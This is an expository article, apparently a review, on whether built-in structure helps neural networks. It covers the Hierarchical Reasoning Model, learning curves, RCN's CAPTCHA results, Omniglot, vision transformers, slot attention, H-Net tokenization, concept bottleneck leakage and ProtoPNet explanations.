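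Mazes also need little refinement. The share of valid paths rose from 24.7% in the first segment to 88.7% in the second, then levelled off near 93%. On Sudoku, accuracy improved gradually over the segments, so the same architecture had learned to divide the work differently on the two tasks.

### Information that a probe can read

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a fact about the puzzle from one of the states. Probes predicted whether a digit in the current answer also appeared elsewhere in its row, with 88.3% accuracy from the high-level state and 88.2% from the low-level state. On mazes, probes could also predict facts about the whole path from either state. The probes therefore did not show the different roles that the two states had in the replacement experiments.

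Each probe defines a direction w in the space of possible states. To find out whether the network uses that direction, Rodrigues and Kang removed it:

z ← z − (zᵀw) w,

where w has length 1. This leaves the other 511 directions unchanged. The effect on the answers was small and about the same as when they removed a random direction. A probe can evidently read information along a direction that has no special importance for the network's output. This doesn't prove that HRM ignores repeated digits, because the same information could also be present in the remaining directions.

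They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each state with a few active features from a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. In a version of HRM trained without the gradient shortcut, either removal lowered accuracy by 29.6 points. Removing the 16 most active features lowered accuracy slightly more than removing 16 random ones, but this difference disappeared with larger sets. HRM therefore does not depend mainly on the features that these methods identify, and no small set of important features was found.

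### What to call the two modules

Wang and colleagues named the two levels for what they intended the modules to do. The interventions give little reason to call the high-level module a planner. On Sudoku, its state behaves like a draft of the answer, which fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's interpretation better. On mazes, the draft is mostly in the low-level module's state, so the labels "answer" and "working notes" don't fit there either. A name based on one task can be wrong for another even when the architecture is the same.

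"Slow" and "fast" are safer names, because they describe how often each state updates, which the designer sets. A more specific name needs evidence from intervening on the states during the task in question. Rodrigues and Kang point out that the two-state design makes such interventions easier, since an experimenter can freeze or replace one state and leave the other alone.

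## How the benefit changes with more data and larger models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned from about 1,000 puzzles, but networks with a single state matched it on the same puzzles. Learning from little data therefore isn't by itself evidence that a hierarchy helps. A better test is to train a structured model and a general one on increasing amounts of the same data. If Sutton's argument is right, the structured model will do better at first but lose its advantage as the data grows.

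### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's test error against the number of training examples. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) notes that error often falls as a power law. A simple version is

error = E + A / n^b,

where n is the number of examples, E is the error that no amount of data removes, A sets how much error there is to remove, and b sets how fast it falls. E corresponds to approximation error, and the other term to estimation error.

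The table shows error rates, in percent, for three invented models with b = 1/2. The first has slightly wrong parts built in (E = 8, A = 100), the second has the right parts built in (E = 2, A = 100), and the third is a general network (E = 2, A = 400).

| Training examples | Slightly wrong parts | Right parts | General network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 42.0 |
| 400 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 22.0 |
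| 2,500 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The first and third curves cross at 2,500 examples. Someone who tested only one dataset size would conclude that the wrong parts improve performance by nine points if they used 400 examples, or reduce it by three if they used 10,000.

The model with the right parts always has a lower error, although the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 0.3. Its advantage in data stays the same, because the general network always needs 16 times as many examples to reach the same error. That advantage can grow if the structured model also has a larger b, as the matched convolutional network did on Cagnetta and colleagues' artificial languages.

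A general network that is too small has a high E, which a larger one would lower. A structured model may therefore seem to keep its advantage only because nobody compared it with a large enough general network.

### Reading CAPTCHAs from a few letters

The Recursive Cortical Network, or RCN, is a well-known case of learning from few examples. Dileep George and co-authors at the company Vicarious presented it in 2017 in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Among other things, it reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs.

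RCN represents an object's contours separately from its surface colour and texture. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes the contour hierarchy as alternating between two kinds of node. A feature node is on or off and stands for pieces that belong together, such as the two slopes and the crossbar of an A. A pooling node picks one of several variants of a piece, such as the same crossbar slightly higher or lower. Sideways connections make neighbouring choices compatible, so if one slope shifts, the crossbar shifts with it and the outline stays connected. The network reads an image by searching for the combination of letters, positions and variants that best explains the contours.

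RCN solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA puzzles after training on five examples of each character, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. People solve 87.4%, according to Inside Science. International Business Times' *Captcha Hack* gives success rates of 64.4% for BotDetect's puzzles, 57.4% for Yahoo's and 57.1% for PayPal's. RCN's rates are all well above 1%, the point at which the researchers regard a CAPTCHA as useless. Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* reports that they could raise accuracy to as much as 90% by optimising RCN for one style.

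The researchers, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2017), said that a convolutional network needed a training set 50,000 times as large as RCN's. Press reports also mention a factor of 300, but that figure comes from a different task, reading text in photographs of scenes. RCN outperformed the deep networks of the time on that task with 300 times less data.

These comparisons give only one point on each learning curve, so they don't show whether RCN would still lead if it also had millions of examples. Letters are also close to an ideal case for RCN, because contours define a letter and its colour hardly matters. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) acknowledge that the more an algorithm assumes, the easier learning becomes but the fewer problems it can solve. They hope to find assumptions in the brain that are specific enough to speed up learning but still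 apply widely.

### Handwritten characters as programs

In 2015, Brenden Lake and co-authors built even more knowledge about writing into a method called Bayesian program learning. It represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the smaller pen movements that make up each stroke, and where the strokes meet. Running it again with small variations produces new examples of the same character.

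The method was tested on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. In the main classification test, the model gets one image of a new character and 20 candidates from the same alphabet, one of which shows that character in someone else's handwriting. It infers programs from the drawings and picks the candidate that best accounts for the new image. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the method did at least as well as the people who took the test.

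Before seeing the single example in what researchers call one-shot learning, the model had already learned from other alphabets which strokes and joins are common, and its designers had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) calls this a rather free interpretation of "one-shot". A fair count of the data would include those other alphabets, both for this method and for its rivals.

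General networks took years to catch up with Bayesian program learning on one-shot classification. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reported notable progress on this task but noted that many researchers had made it easier. They saw less progress on their other four tasks, which include drawing new examples. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) explains that most papers took the candidates from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. In the hardest setup, with one alphabet and no artificially altered copies of the training images, Bayesian program learning had held the record. By 2024, deep learning models were close to optimal on one-shot classification, according to *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes*.

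Adding altered copies of training examples is another way to build in knowledge. For example, adding slightly tilted characters trains the network to treat a tilted character as the same character. Part of the gap may therefore have closed because researchers put their assumptions into the data instead of the architecture.

### Part crops with one and five photographs

Photographs are a harder test because the parts of photographed objects vary much more than pen strokes. Li and colleagues used PartImageNet++ to test whether part annotations help a model learn new classes from one or five photographs each. In every trial, the model chose among five classes.

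They changed two existing methods. DeepEMD compares two photographs by matching regions of one with regions of the other, and it normally picks the regions at random. They replaced these with the boxes around annotated parts. The second method, Meta-Baseline, describes each photograph with a single feature vector. They added three small branches, which process close-ups of the three largest parts, and combined the results as

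α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + (1 − α₁ − α₂ − α₃) g,

where g is the vector for the whole image, the ps are the vectors for the parts, and training sets the weights α.

| Method | One photograph per class | Five photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEMD | 62.8 | 77.8 |
| DeepEMD with parts | 64.0 | 78.7 |
| Meta-Baseline | 73.8 | 90.6 |
| Meta-Baseline with parts | 74.7 | 91.3 |

Using parts raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points, while going from one photograph per class to five raised it by about 15 points or more. The benefit of parts did not clearly fade with more data. The gain in points was slightly smaller with five photographs than with one, as one would expect if more data replaces built-in knowledge, but there were also fewer errors left to remove. Parts removed 3.4% of Meta-Baseline's errors with one photograph and 7.4% with five. For DeepEMD, the share rose from 3.2% to 4.1%.

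The DeepEMD comparison is the cleaner of the two because the new branches give Meta-Baseline extra parameters and close-ups of the object. Li and colleagues didn't test the same branches with random close-ups, and they report no margins of error for differences of about one point.

### Convolution against transformers

In computer vision, the best-known case of more data reversing the advantage of a built-in bias involves convolution, a much weaker bias than a list of parts. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and co-authors at Google introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of this bias. It cuts an image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer, so it must learn from the data that neighbouring patches are related.

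"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compares vision transformers with convolutional networks after pretraining on collections of about 1.3 million, 14 million and 300 million photographs. With the smallest collection, the transformers were less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size, but they overtook the convolutional networks as the collections grew. Convolution is a good bias for photographs, but in this comparison it became a handicap once there was enough data.

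*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found a similar pattern using a different measure: how closely a network's internal responses match those in the visual areas of a primate's brain. Fully convolutional networks matched fairly well even before training. Networks with weaker biases needed more training data to match as well, and on large datasets the differences between architectures mostly disappeared. The gap closed without clearly reversing, which looks more like the result for the right parts in the invented table than for the wrong ones.

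### Ten architectures at several sizes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested whether a design that works well in a small language model also works well in a large one. They trained more than 100 models, ranging from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, using ten architectures. The table shows scores for four of the designs on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The Evolved Transformer, produced by an automated search, mixes attention with convolution. The lightweight convolution model combines each word mainly with its neighbours. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text from layer to layer, creating a simple fixed hierarchy.

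| Size | Transformer | Evolved | Lightweight convolution | Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 49.4 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 59.9 | 58.5 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 65.6 | 67.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes and behind at the other three. Lightweight convolution fell further behind as the models grew, from 5.6 points to 17.4. Tay and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks require the model to compare two passages in its input, which convolutions aren't equipped to do. The plain transformer improved faster with size than the other nine designs, though it wasn't always the best at a given size.

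The Funnel Transformer's deficit grew from 7.5 points to 13.5, yet it predicted missing text almost as well as the plain transformer at every size. Its score on the training objective alone would have hidden most of the problem. The Funnel Transformer does less computation than a plain transformer of the same nominal size, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the XL version used more computation than the plain Large transformer and still scored ten points lower.

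This study varied model size and computation but trained every model for the same number of steps on the same text, so it tests Sutton's prediction for larger models but not for more data. The training setup came from earlier work on the plain transformer and may have favoured that design.

### Slots for objects

Object-centric models divide a scene into objects without being told which objects to expect. Most of them now use slot attention, a 2020 method that assigns the image to a set number of vectors called slots. An ordinary network first turns the image into a grid with a feature vector hᵢ at each position i. The slots then compete for the positions. Leaving out some learned transformations, position i gives slot j the weight

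w(i,j) = exp(sⱼ · hᵢ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ · hᵢ),

and each slot moves towards the average of the positions it has won:

sⱼ ← Σᵢ w(i,j) hᵢ / Σᵢ w(i,j).

If there are two slots and a position's match scores with them are 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of the position's weight. After a few rounds, each slot ideally holds one object. Training needs no labels because a decoder reconstructs the image, or a pretrained network's features, from the slots alone.

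The competition resembles capsule routing, but a slot isn't tied to a type of part, so the same slot can represent a bicycle in one image and a dog in the next. The model therefore learns how to divide the scene, but the designer sets the number of slots, typically seven for real photographs.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argued that general segmentation models have made slot models unnecessary for finding objects. On artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects, they measured how well predicted outlines overlapped the true ones. The best slot model scored 29.9, a segmentation model trained on 151,000 images scored 63.8, and Segment Anything scored 69.7. The segmentation models learned from images with outlines already marked and the slot models did not, so the gap reflects the labels as much as the architecture.

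They then asked whether separating objects helps a classifier that relies too much on backgrounds. Their method cuts out each object, puts it on a grey background, classifies it with a pretrained network and keeps the answer for the object that seems to be the main one. The results in the table use masks from the smaller segmentation model. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the table gives accuracy on the group of images with the worst results.

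| Test | Whole image | Object chosen using the true label | Object chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 96.0 | 86.8 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 68.0 | 60.4 |

The best results come from a method that uses the true label to pick the cut-out that looks most like the correct class, so it can't be used in practice. Rubinstein and colleagues present it as a measure of what good object selection could achieve. Without the true label, the gains were smaller, and on ImageNet-9 cutting out objects made results worse. The main remaining difficulty was choosing the relevant object rather than finding the objects.

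### Slots against dense features

Rubinstein and colleagues also complained that hardly anyone had tested whether object-centric models need less data. Two papers from February 2026 examine more than whether models can find objects, and they seem at first to disagree.

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, connected slot models to language models and trained the combination on more than a million image-text examples. On a test of choosing the true caption from two similar ones, their best slot model scored 77.3% with a 3-billion-parameter language model and 83.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. DINOv2, a general vision network without slots, scored 82.1% and 88.1%. The larger language model raised both scores but left the gap at about five points. Slot models came closer to DINOv2 on photographs with unusual textures and backgrounds.

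DINOv2 passed 196 vectors per image to the language model, while the slot models passed only seven, so the gap may reflect how much information the language model received.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) controlled for this using artificial scenes. They trained networks to answer questions about images and tested them on combinations of shape, size and material that never appeared in training. The table gives the accuracy of a small and a larger question-answering network in one of their three artificial worlds. "Dense" means DINOv2's full set of 256 vectors, and "slots" means seven slots computed from DINOv2's features.

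| Share of combinations in training | Small, dense | Small, slots | Larger, dense | Larger, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most when the network answering the questions was small. Dense features did better only with a larger network and varied training data. The differences were much smaller in the other two worlds, where slots scored between 3.5 points lower and 1.6 points higher than dense features.

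Kapl and colleagues also drew learning curves for one of those worlds, using 1,024 to 40,000 training images. With the small network, slots did better at every size. With the larger one, dense features caught up only at 40,000 images. The slots' lead on small training sets means little, however, because up to about 8,000 images both kinds of model did little better, if at all, than a network given only the questions.

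To test whether slots help merely by being compact, DINOv2's output was compressed to seven vectors by another method. Slots did better in all nine comparisons that used the small network and in seven of the nine that used the larger one, so the division into objects probably helps beyond making the representation compact. However, the slot models, unlike DINOv2, had an extra stage of training on images from the same artificial world.

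The two papers are compatible if slots do better with less data and smaller models, and general networks do better with more data and larger models. Singh and colleagues used large language models and over a million examples, a scale at which a general network should do better. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it, and Singh and colleagues' photographs and questions also differ from Kapl and colleagues' artificial scenes.

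Even when a network is given the true properties of every object, it can still fail on new combinations. Kapl and colleagues tested such a network. It answered nearly all questions about new combinations correctly after training on 80% of the possible combinations, but its accuracy was below 80% after training on 20%. The variety of the training data also mattered more than the quantity. Training on about 16,000 images from the most varied set usually worked as well as training on 40,000 from the next most varied.

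### Learning where to cut a sequence

Language models depend on a fixed decomposition of text. Before a model processes any text, a tokenizer cuts it into common fragments, such as short words and pieces of longer ones. Its designers choose the vocabulary before training and don't change it afterward. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, a model that replaces the tokenizer with a hierarchy that learns where to cut.

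A small network first reads the raw bytes, the numbers that encode each character, and gives each one a vector. A routing module compares neighbouring vectors and computes the probability of a cut before position t:

p_t = ½ (1 − cosine of the angle between q_t and k_(t−1)),

where q_t and k_(t−1) are learned transformations of the vectors at t and at the position before it. If they point the same way, p_t is 0, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 1. H-Net cuts wherever p_t is at least 0.5. It keeps only the vector at each cut and passes this shorter sequence to a large main network. Another small network then combines the output with the details from the first one to predict the next byte.

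A cut is an all-or-nothing choice, so ordinary training gets no gradient from it. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output z with the previous blended result:

z̄_t = P_t z_t + (1 − P_t) z̄_(t−1),

where t now numbers the chunks and P_t is the probability of the cut that began chunk t. A confident cut leaves the chunk's own output almost unchanged, and a doubtful one mixes in about half of what came before. The prediction now changes smoothly with the probability, so training can make useful cuts more likely. When Hwang and colleagues removed this step, the share of positions that H-Net kept fluctuated wildly and its predictions got much worse. This is the same problem of optimisation that modules had on artificial tasks, but with a remedy that works.

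A second part of the loss keeps H-Net from cutting everywhere or almost nowhere. If F is the share of positions it keeps, G is the average cut probability and the target is one cut in N positions, this part is

N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1) F G + (1 − F)(1 − G)].

For N = 6, it equals 1 when F and G are both 1/6 and rises to 6 if the network cuts at every byte. So the designer still sets the rough chunk size and the number of levels, while the data determine where the cuts fall.

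### Having a hierarchy and fixing it

Hwang and colleagues trained several designs on the same English text with nearly the same computation per byte. The table shows each design's average accuracy on seven language tasks and how many bits it needs to encode a byte of new text (lower is better).

| How the model groups bytes | Bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping (MambaByte) | 0.845 | 44.3 |
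| H-Net, a cut every six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary transformer with GPT-2's tokenizer | 0.756 | 53.3 |
| H-Net, cuts at spaces and similar characters | 0.755 | 53.4 |
| H-Net, learned cuts | 0.755 | 53.6 |
| H-Net, learned cuts at two levels | 0.743 | 55.5 |

The hierarchy helped a lot here, even with cuts at arbitrary places. Much of the advantage comes from saving computation. A model without grouping has to run its whole network on every byte, so with the same compute it could have only 190 million parameters, compared with 680 to 870 million for the H-Nets.

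Fixed cuts hurt performance only when they were in bad places, such as every six bytes, which ignores where words begin and end. Cutting at spaces did as well as learned cuts. The one-level H-Net learned to put most of its cuts at spaces, so the designer's rule was already close to the learned one in English.

The rule of cutting at spaces and similar characters worked poorly on Chinese, which has no spaces between words. It needed 0.748 bits per byte, compared with 0.740 for the ordinary tokenizer and 0.703 for learned cuts at two levels. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the rule scored 62.9%, the tokenizer 59.9% and the learned cuts 66.3%. On computer code, where spaces and line breaks mark much of the structure, the rule and the learned cuts again tied, at 0.316 bits per byte, ahead of the tokenizer at 0.338.

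Neither the Chinese result nor the best English score isolates the effect of learning the cuts, because in both cases the learned model had two levels and the rule-based one had only one. A rule-based model with two levels, such as words and clauses, would show how much of the gain comes from the extra level. It would be hard to build because no character reliably ends a clause. Learned cuts have the practical advantage of not requiring such a rule.

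*H-Net++* (2025) extended the method to Persian, whose words often carry several prefixes and suffixes. It compressed text 12% better than a GPT-2-style model and beat a model that splits text every 256 bytes. The second result is only weak evidence against fixed-length splits in general, because 256 bytes is far longer than a word.

Hwang and colleagues found the largest saving in data on human DNA, where H-Net matched the performance of models without a hierarchy using about 3.6 times less data. But the H-Nets had about twice as many parameters, and the comparison included no version with fixed cuts. The result therefore supports having a hierarchy but does not show whether it should be learned.

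H-Net was also more accurate on text with typing noise, such as random capitals and repeated letters. Among the larger versions, average accuracy on noisy text was 40.9% with two learned levels and 32.3% with the ordinary tokenizer. The version that cut text at spaces scored 39.8%, so most of this benefit seems to come from reading bytes. The tests did not include adversarial attacks.

The learning curves for these larger versions, with 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, cross in the direction Sutton would expect. The tokenizer's fixed vocabulary gave the transformer an early lead, but H-Net overtook it after 200 billion bytes with cuts at spaces, 100 billion with one learned level, and 30 billion with two. H-Net's lead was still widening when training ended.

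## Whether built-in parts make a model easier to understand

H-Net learned to split English text into chunks, most of which are words that anyone can recognise, but recognising a word doesn't tell a person what the model does with it. The claim that built-in parts make a model easier to understand conflates three questions, each of which needs its own test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does a component match a concept that people recognise? | Compare its output with people's labels on new inputs |
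| Does the model use the component as its label implies? | Change the component's value and see whether the answer changes accordingly, and check whether it carries information that the label leaves out |
| Does knowing the parts let a person predict the whole? | Ask people to predict the model's answers or find its mistakes |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, probes could decode facts about a puzzle from directions that hardly affected the answer.

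### Concept bottleneck models

The most direct way to build in readable parts is to make a network predict named concepts before it computes an answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed how to do this with almost any network. The first part of the network, g, turns an input x into one score for each concept on a list that people wrote. The second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer is a grade for how severe the arthritis is.

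Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, g learns from the concept labels and f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together on the loss

L = L_answer + λ L_concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The table shows the results for arthritis (the typical error on a scale from 0 to 3) and for photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

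| Model | Arthritis error | Birds misclassified | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary network, concept labels in training | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

The bottleneck did not increase error on x-rays, probably because doctors use the same ten features to grade arthritis. On birds, it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error, and the best classifier used the concept labels but had no bottleneck. Similarly, with part labels on ImageNet, a network that was not required to use the parts did at least as well as one that was.

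The concept scores matched people's labels well. The 9.3% figure for the ordinary network comes from simple classifiers that predicted the same attributes from its internal features, so training on concepts made the attributes much easier to read from a network.

Koh and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the concepts in the right way by replacing some scores with the true values, as a doctor might when correcting the model. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped most with independent training. In a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight, correcting them made the answers slightly worse.

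### How a concept score can hide other information

Suppose a wheel detector gives bicycles a score of 0.95 and prams a score of 0.85. A person who reads either score will conclude that the picture contains wheels. But the classifier f can use a threshold of 0.9 to tell bicycles from prams by this score alone. If someone corrects a pram's score to 1 because it has wheels, f's answer changes to "bicycle". Researchers use the term leakage for cases where a concept's score carries information that the concept doesn't.

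Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a lot of leakage in jointly trained models. They trained models to predict arthritis from x-rays using one concept each, and compared each with a model given that concept's true value. The joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, and the errors with true values ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. For the tenth concept, the errors were 0.44 and 0.80. A concept alone can't predict arthritis that much better than its true value does, so the score must have carried other information from the x-ray. With independent training, the errors were close to those with true values.

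Margeloiu and colleagues also made maps of the pixels that most affect each bird concept. For "wing pattern", the map covered the whole bird. They suspect the mapping methods may be part of the cause. Another explanation is that every training bird of a species is labelled with the same attributes, so a network can get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from its beak.

Training g without showing it the final task avoids rewarding it for encoding the answer in its concept scores, but the scores can still help predict the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. A classifier that used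 the two scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The scores are useful because they are probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it gets a higher score for "is a 4" even though neither is a 4. The scores thus show roughly where each image lies relative to the others, and odd and even digits tend to lie in different places.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint model to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave it labels for the signs of only two. They measured how often the model scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting a tie as half. The best possible result from the two true signs alone is 0.875, because one sign is positive and the other negative in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter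 of all pairs are ties. The joint model reached 0.999, which means it had passed the third sign through the scores for the other two.

Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't reliably help, because the unit often failed to learn it. Making the concepts uncorrelated didn't stop leakage either. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept removes the finer detail in a score, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture much of what distinguishes the images.

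### Remedies and what they cost

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the original design requires each score to contain information about its concept but lets it contain other information too. They add a penalty to discourage this. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the concept is "wheel", a score that always equals its target can't also indicate whether the wheel belongs to a bicycle or a pram.

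The table shows the effect on Shapes3D, a set of simple artificial scenes, and on CIFAR-10. Leakage here measures how much the scores reveal about properties that are not on the concept list. It is the share of the uncertainty about those properties that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts remove.

| Model | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
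|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The task on Shapes3D was to name an object's shape from concepts that describe other things. Those concepts support an accuracy of only about 30%, yet the ordinary concept bottleneck scored 100%, so nearly all of its success came from leakage. With the weak penalty, accuracy was still 100%, although measured leakage was only 2.5%. That measure tracks the colours of the floor and wall, so it did not include the shape information that was still leaking.

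On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty hardly reduced leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images. The penalty did make corrections more reliable. Correcting many concepts in ordinary concept bottlenecks sometimes increased the error, but corrections worked better with weak and medium penalties than in any other design tested.

A hierarchy may also make a model easier to understand. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single list of concepts with a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Its main theoretical result is that if an image network's features have d dimensions, a flat list of roughly d meaningless, randomly chosen concepts is enough to keep all the classes separable, whereas a tree with m decisions needs roughly m × d. With 512 dimensions and ten decisions, the flat list needs about 500 random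 concepts and the tree about 5,000. The tree therefore leaves less room for accuracy unrelated to the concepts' meaning, but the result doesn't rule out leakage through meaningful concepts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts which other concepts and which answers each concept can influence. It also defines leakage more intuitively, as the model's accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. By that definition, the ordinary concept bottleneck model had about 70 points of leakage on Shapes3D.

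Accuracy alone can't reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar concept and task scores but different amounts of leakage. It proposes two measures: how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does, and how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than their true values do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied these measures to four designs. An energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together, came out almost perfect, with 0.0017 on the first measure compared with 0.0523 for the original design, because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. By Almudévar and colleagues' measure of leakage in the internal representation, the same kind of model leaked more on Shapes3D than a network with no concepts. A low leakage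 score is therefore of little use unless changing the concepts also changes the answer.

Some designers deliberately give the predictor another route from the image to the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting concept-based models to their concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. If the concept list is incomplete, which is a form of misspecification, the designer has to accept either less accurate answers or concepts that encode information beyond what their names describe.

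### Whether concepts help people decide

Koh and colleagues simulated the doctor who corrects the model. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested real people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with 363 participants in one study and 342 in another. Each participant classified ten items. The first study used legitimate and fraudulent emails, with concepts such as "time pressure". The second used photographs of two sparrow species, with concepts such as "striped chest". The model's answer was right for eight of the ten items. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

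| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Help from the model improved accuracy, but people who saw the concepts were not significantly more accurate overall in either study than people who saw only the answer. Concepts helped when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

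About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When they were excluded, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, compared with 79% for people shown only the model's answer, a difference that was just statistically significant. But people who choose to experiment with a model may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding the same kind of participant had no effect in the email study.

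People were more likely to change a concept when the model had got it wrong. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%, which fits the idea that judging whether an email shows "time pressure" is more a matter of opinion than judging whether a sparrow has a striped chest. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to see and people use them.

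### Prototypes and the bird's head on its stomach

A prototype-part network needs no concept list because its explanations refer to examples. Chaofan Chen and co-authors introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in 2019. Its explanation for assigning a bird to a species is that the bird's head looks like the head in a certain training photograph.

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. ProtoPNet then compares the vector z at each position with each prototype p by the score

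s = log[(‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)],

where ‖z − p‖ is the distance between the two and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, a distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7 and a distance of 0.02 gives 3.9. The network keeps each prototype's highest score over all positions and adds these up, with weights, to choose the class. Near the end of training, it moves every prototype onto the nearest vector from a real training image of the same class, so that people can see the patch it stands for.

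The explanation is useful only if patches that are close together in the network's features also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this condition can fail in both directions. They first took a correctly classified image of a bird and a prototype that showed a bird's head. Using projected gradient descent, they changed small regions of the image by at most 8/255 per pixel to raise the prototype's score on the stomach and lower it on the head. The prototype then matched the stomach, with a higher score than before. People could not see the changes, and the network still named the right species. An attacker can therefore ruin an explanation without changing the prediction, and a test of robust accuracy would not detect this.

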